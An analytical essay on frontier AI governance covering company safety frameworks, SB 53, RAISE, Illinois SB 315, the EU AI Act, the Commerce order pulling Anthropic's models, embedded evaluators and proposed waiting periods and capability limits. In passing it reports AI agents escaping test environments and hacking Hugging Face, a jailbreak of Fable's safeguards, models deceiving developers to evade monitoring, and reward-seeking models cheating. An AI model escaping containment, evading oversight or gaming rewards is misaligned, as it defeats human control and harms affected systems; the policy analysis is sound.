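Most AI companies have written little that a court could enforce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

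Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The researchers say a framework should commit the company to pause development or deployment if it cannot achieve the safeguards it needs. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for pausing, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, so standards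 could slip across the industry without any company breaking a rule.

The scores are partly subjective. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which helped develop the ideal they used as a benchmark, and they scored companies' written documents rather than their actions. But their finding about pauses is based on the documents' wording, which anyone can read. Anthropic's score also predates its February 2026 rewrite.

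SB 53 may encourage companies to make vague commitments, since they can be fined for breaking a firm promise but not for making a weak one. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments before the law took effect, without a clear justification, so the law cannot be the only cause.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, contained a stronger rule. It banned large developers from deploying a model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", regardless of what the developer had promised. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed both the ban and a requirement for yearly independent audits. The governor negotiated the amendment with lawmakers and signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York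 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This was nine months before the law takes effect in January 2027, so the ban was never in force.

California had made similar concessions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped independent audits planned from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

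Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

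An auditor could discover that a company had crossed a threshold without declaring it, which outsiders can rarely establish. But the auditor cannot stop anything, and a yearly report may arrive long after the model's release. The audits also don't start until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), interprets the law as delaying the framework requirement until then too.

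The European Union has more power over both the rules and the models. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, so a company cannot simply remove the parts it finds inconvenient. The Next Web reported that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers.

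| | Outside check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | None required | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| European Union | Evaluation by the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

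The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the New York figure comes from a November 2026 report by The Paypers. The European maximum would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A fine that large could change whether a company releases a model, if the company believed the Commission would impose it.

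### The first enforcement cases

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can judge that allegation without considering what OpenAI had promised, and OpenAI cannot change the standard by editing its framework. But such a lawsuit comes after the damage. It can make other companies more careful, though it does not stop a model when a danger appears.

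SB 53's incident-reporting rules fit this case poorly. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. This break-in seems to have injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, so it could lead to a long argument over whether the company had to report it.

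Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers argued the AI Act's research exemption applies to such tests. If they are right, the Commission can restrict a model that a company sells but may have little power over a more dangerous one that the company is still testing. The investigations will be an early sign of whether European law covers the testing stage, when these incidents happened.

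### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic gave only a small number of users access to Mythos 5, which lacked those safeguards.

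On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a government license before any foreigner could use either model, even a foreigner working at Anthropic in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards. He said the jailbreak made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a handful of minor security flaws. It said the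 government already knew of these flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

The letter, which Rozenshtein calls "standardless", did not say how dangerous a model had to be. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground specifies a level of hacking ability, or a success rate for jailbreaks, at which a model must come off the market.

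On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. It ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), and Anthropic restored the models the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The letter had no known release condition, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed the problem or the government had given in to pressure. Rozenshtein notes that both sides wanted a quick end, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

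The order does show that an outside holder with real penalties can make a company comply. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an official told Axios the administration had earlier pressed Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined. Anthropic then obeyed the letter the same evening. The company's view of the danger had not changed, but the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

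Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticized the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions in which the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely is not an export, and to a bill in Congress that would be unnecessary if the department already had the power to restrict remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

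Others suspected that the government was acting on a grudge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, which made it harder to believe that the decision was only about a jailbreak.

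The government's defenders also had reasonable arguments. Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks believed, months of public consultation would have made no sense.

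Few people checked the decision, and speed does not explain why. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed it and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) urged the department to publish the threat it was addressing and the steps that would end the restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could also publish a control based on technical limits for all models. Developers could then know the threshold in advance and strengthen their safeguards before reaching it, whereas a secret standard gives them little guidance on how to avoid having a model stopped.

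### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
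| How a model is stopped | The government blocks it | It stays unreleased until the government approves it | The Commerce Secretary blocks its release or issues an emergency order |
| What justifies the stop | Danger, with no binding federal safety standards | The developer has not won approval | Unacceptable danger, judged alongside binding government standards |
| Who tests the model | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |

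MONITOR has the strongest default because a model stays unreleased if officials hesitate, much as the Pressler Amendment stopped aid by default. Under the other two, someone in government has to decide to block a model and defend that decision to its developer. The drawback of MONITOR's default is that a slow regulator could hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones.

However, a rule about release would not have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. SAFE AI would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally. It would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

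Most of SAFE AI's measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency power would begin almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That standard is clearer than "unacceptable risk" and would suit a working cyberweapon, but it fits the automation of AI research much less well, because that danger may grow for months without looking immediate.

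Under all three proposals, companies would no longer control the rule. The original July version of FRONTIER would also have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so states could add tripwires that a reluctant federal administration would not.

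The Commerce Department faces pressure too. Officials may avoid finding a company's models dangerous if the government relies on them, or be too eager to find them dangerous if it is feuding with the company. Independent testers would help counter the reluctance by producing evidence that officials find hard to ignore, but a developer needs a way to appeal against findings driven by a feud.

SAFE AI's sponsors promise "due process", but their announcement does not describe an appeal. An ordinary court case would be little use to a company in Anthropic's position, since the June order lasted less than three weeks. A better rule would keep the stop in force during the appeal, since otherwise a developer could release a dangerous model simply by filing one. SB 53 already keeps court orders against whistleblower retaliation in force while the employer appeals. The rule should also give the judges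 a short, fixed deadline, because without one a mistaken stop could last for months.

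## Outside evaluators and proposed waiting periods for AI development

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies said AI development should slow down. Since then Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and their executives have proposed a legal waiting period and shared limits on how capable AI may become. The evaluators can report what they find but cannot stop a training run. The waiting period and the limits are still proposals.

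### Agreeing to slow down

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modeled on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. All the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant it and thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead."

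On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and predicted that AI companies would slow down voluntarily (*OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Six days later, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of models could behave. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

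Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying those models. Amodei thinks today's models have enough faults worth studying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. It was easy to endorse because it did not say how much development should slow. Amodei wrote that "pacing" did not mean halting training, and Hassabis said the details still needed work.

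David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to shape regulation for their own benefit. His suspicion was reasonable, because congressional elections were seven weeks away and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a mandatory pause, which gave the companies good reason to prefer a milder plan of their own.

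OpenAI paused some training after a model escaped its test environment, and Anthropic later postponed its next model, although no law required them to. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the legislation Amodei now proposes would cover only companies at or near the frontier. It would exempt most small competitors, but a startup that caught up with the leaders would have to follow the same rules.

### Evaluators with badges and laptops

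Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic promised in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give evaluators from several organizations the kind of access its own risk assessment teams have. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how much AI research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

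In October Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. For METR's November assessment, however, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, which is better than a report that only looks complete, but they still cannot check that evidence, which matters most.

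OpenAI announced agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay could do more damage than a redaction, because if an evaluator finds a problem with a training run in March and publishes in June, the run may be over before anyone outside can object.

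No law requires either company to admit evaluators, so each could presumably end the arrangement, though it would lose some public trust, particularly if the evaluators had just reported bad news. A company could also apply pressure more quietly, by narrowing the scope of the next assessment or choosing a friendlier organization. A firm that depends on the company's fees is more vulnerable to such pressure than METR, a nonprofit that raises donations.

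The evaluators observe and report. In Amodei's description, they verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and help assess whether its models and training methods are aligned. The company can continue a run that an evaluator considers dangerous, because the evaluators have no veto over training, unlike the senior executives who review OpenAI's largest training runs.

### How far the bank comparison goes

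Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, whom American regulators station inside large banks. Both work close enough to the business to see problems before they would appear in an annual report, but there are large legal differences between them.

| | Resident bank examiners | Evaluators inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A government regulator | An independent organization |
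| Right of access | The law requires the bank to open its books | The company agrees to it |
| Findings | Mostly confidential | Public, with redactions |
| What can follow a bad finding | The regulator can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers | The evaluator can publish |

A national bank also pays for its supervision through compulsory fees, so it cannot cut off an examiner's funding in retaliation for a harsh report. AI evaluators have the advantage of being able to speak to the public, which bank examiners usually cannot do, partly because news of a weak bank could cause a run on it.

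Examiners who have legal power do not always use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve. Supervisors had found many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. METR's staff would also be tempted to give a cooperative company a little more time, and even if they resisted that temptation, they could not force the company to act.

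Under Amodei's outline for legislation, government testers or licensed private testers could block both a model's release and its internal training, according to Parekh. Embedded evaluators would keep their current access but would not have this power. That division could work well, because the people running a project may be more candid with evaluators who cannot shut it down. It depends on the testers acting on what the evaluators report.

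### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei also wants a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Amodei compared the wait to the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, calling it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure.

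A wait like this needs much less judgment than a danger threshold. Applying Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires estimating how fast AI would be improving without AI's help, and METR's estimates of the acceleration varied widely with the method. For a 60-day wait, somebody only has to decide whether a model is much better than the last one and then count days from the end of training. Staff can start the wait without accusing colleagues of building something harmful, because nobody has to show that the model is dangerous, and the wait can end without anyone certifying that the model is safe.

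Companies can also plan for the delay. If a developer finishes a much stronger model every 120 days, the rule keeps each new model out of the developer's research for half that time. That slows research, but managers can put the delay in next year's schedule, which they cannot do with a pause of unknown length.

People would still argue over which models count. If the law defined "significantly more capable" as a gain of 5 points on some index over the previous model, a company with a model at 160 could train one that scores 164 and then one that scores 168, and neither would trigger a wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a wait, so that the model at 168 would count as an 8-point gain.

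The starting date is also open to dispute. Developers usually train a model in several stages, and the company would like the waiting period to start after the first. If the remaining stages took 50 days, a 60-day wait would delay its research by only ten days. Counting from the last change to the model before researchers use it would avoid this, but small later updates might then restart the wait.

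The hardest question is what the company may do with the model during the waiting period. Anthropic's 14-day rule allows safety and security work, according to Parekh, which gives safety researchers a head start with the new model. But if the model fixes a bug in the training software, the next model may be both safer and more capable. A good rule would also have to address the possibility that a company could have the new model write training material for an older one, then do research with the improved older model.

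Embedded evaluators would be well suited to checking all this. Logs record which models each team ran and when, so an evaluator could see whether anyone in the pretraining group had used the new model on day 12. This is far easier than determining whether the model could cause a catastrophe.

### How much time the wait would buy

Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

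As a simplified example, suppose researchers work 1.8 times as fast with the old model as without AI, and would work 2 times as fast as without AI with the new one. During a 60-day wait, they do research that would take 108 days without AI (60 × 1.8). With the new model, they would have done it in 54 days, so the wait delays them by only 6 days.

| Speed with old model | Speed with new model | Progress lost in a 60-day wait |
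|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 2 times | 6 days |
| 2 times | 4 times | 30 days |
| 2 times | 10 times | 48 days |

The wait slows research most when a new model is a big improvement, as it should. But it can never delay research by more than 60 days per model, however alarming the improvement is.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's pacing proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Their general point is sound, but the exact number of days deserves little confidence because it comes from one forecasting model of something that has never happened. A waiting period gives people time to examine each new model, but they need another rule for deciding what happens if the examination goes badly. Amodei proposes such a rule, which would bar a company from training or deploying a more capable model without matching gains in safety and security. Applying it would require the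 difficult judgments that a fixed wait avoids.

The small size of the delay also partly addresses the objection about China. Sacks and others warned that American restraint would let Chinese companies catch up. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, which, according to Parekh, he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A delay of 126 days would use up about two thirds of a six-month lead, or a third of a twelve-month one. Some critics object that this delay is too short, and others that it helps China. A rule that delayed development by a full year could satisfy the first group only if China slowed down too.

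Amodei wants to keep export controls on China while seeking agreements with it. He thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. According to ABC News, Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Inspectors could count missiles, but it is much harder to see what a rival's researchers are using a model for.

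### A shared limit on ability

On November 30, the day Amodei published the waiting-period proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

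Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits." That seems too harsh, since a limit that rises only after a company meets a condition can still hold the company back for years. But such a limit works only if someone has set the condition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

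They did suggest a metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four on average, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were picking at random among four words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that models get most of their intelligence from learning to predict text during pretraining, and that other techniques mostly harness it. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's main test text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects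 further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

A single number like this is attractive as a tripwire because it moves gradually and a company can measure it before a model has learned to do anything useful or dangerous. It may also be better than a limit on computing power. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) was unsure that perplexity was the right measure, but preferred it because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If a company learned to train the same model with half the chips, it would stay within a computing limit but still reach a limit on loss.

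### How to stay within the limit and still get ahead

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own curve. But he warned that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures supporting the argument, including scores on Anthropic's index of overall ability.

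| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to let the loss fall below 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could still have built o3, a more capable model that scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

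A limit on loss would therefore push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Models trained that way learn whatever earns the reward, which is sometimes cheating.

Developers can also change the number by adjusting the mix of training data or the format of the test. For example, suppose the test text is half prose and half computer code, and nobody may go below a loss of 0.76. A developer has a model with a loss of 0.90 on prose and 0.60 on code, so its average of 0.75 breaks the limit. The developer retrains it with more code and less prose. The loss rises to 0.98 on prose and falls to 0.55 on code, for an average of 0.765. The new model is within the limit even though it is better at programming, which matters more for automating AI research.

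The companies cannot currently apply a common limit, because each measures loss with its own software. oaoage reports that outsiders can compare how steeply the companies' curves fall but not the loss values themselves. An independent body could fix this by choosing a secret test text and having embedded evaluators run it on every company's models. Keeping the text secret would make it harder to tune a model to the test, but the score would still not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

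Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan proposes tracking several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. More measures give a company more room to argue about how to weigh them, but it would have less room if crossing any one limit triggered the tripwire. In the example, an additional limit of 145 on the ability index would have caught o3.

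### Pausing together

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a plan for AI developers to pause work jointly. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers would be notified and pause related work. They would all study the problem, put safeguards in place, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

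A joint stop would prevent more of the harm than one company stopping alone, so it could be worthwhile even for a company that would achieve too little by itself. A company would also have less reason to hide a failed test if the result stopped its competitors too. But the competitors would have to stop because of another company's result, so they would have strong reason to argue that their own work was unrelated.

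Amodei asked for something similar, without the rules, when he wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. A waiting period is less ambitious than a coordinated pause, since one company's waiting period does not make other companies wait. But it can work without competitors agreeing that a model has failed a test or that the danger has passed.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their plan. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a collective agreement, submit to a shared auditor and all pause if any model failed, or obey a law that required them to test and pause. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of the shared-auditor version exists, but neither company has agreed to pause based on what METR finds at the other.

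Antitrust law makes the middle two versions risky. American courts are very hostile to agreements between competitors to restrict output, and they could see an agreement to delay new models as one. A shared auditor does not remove this risk, because companies can also collude through someone they all deal with. Alaga and Schuett considered this one of the main obstacles to their plan.

Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Both can be right. A company may slow down by itself, and Pachocki's proposal has each company adopt the common limits individually, which carries less legal risk than a private deal. The legal trouble begins when companies exchange promises to wait, and a cautious company would need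 that exchange to protect it from its rivals.

A law that imposed the same wait on everyone would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Congress could also exempt safety agreements that a regulator has approved and published. That might be quicker to pass than a full licensing system, and publication would make it harder for companies to hide terms about prices or customers in a safety agreement. But President Trump pushed back against the September proposals, so companies cannot count on the government's help.
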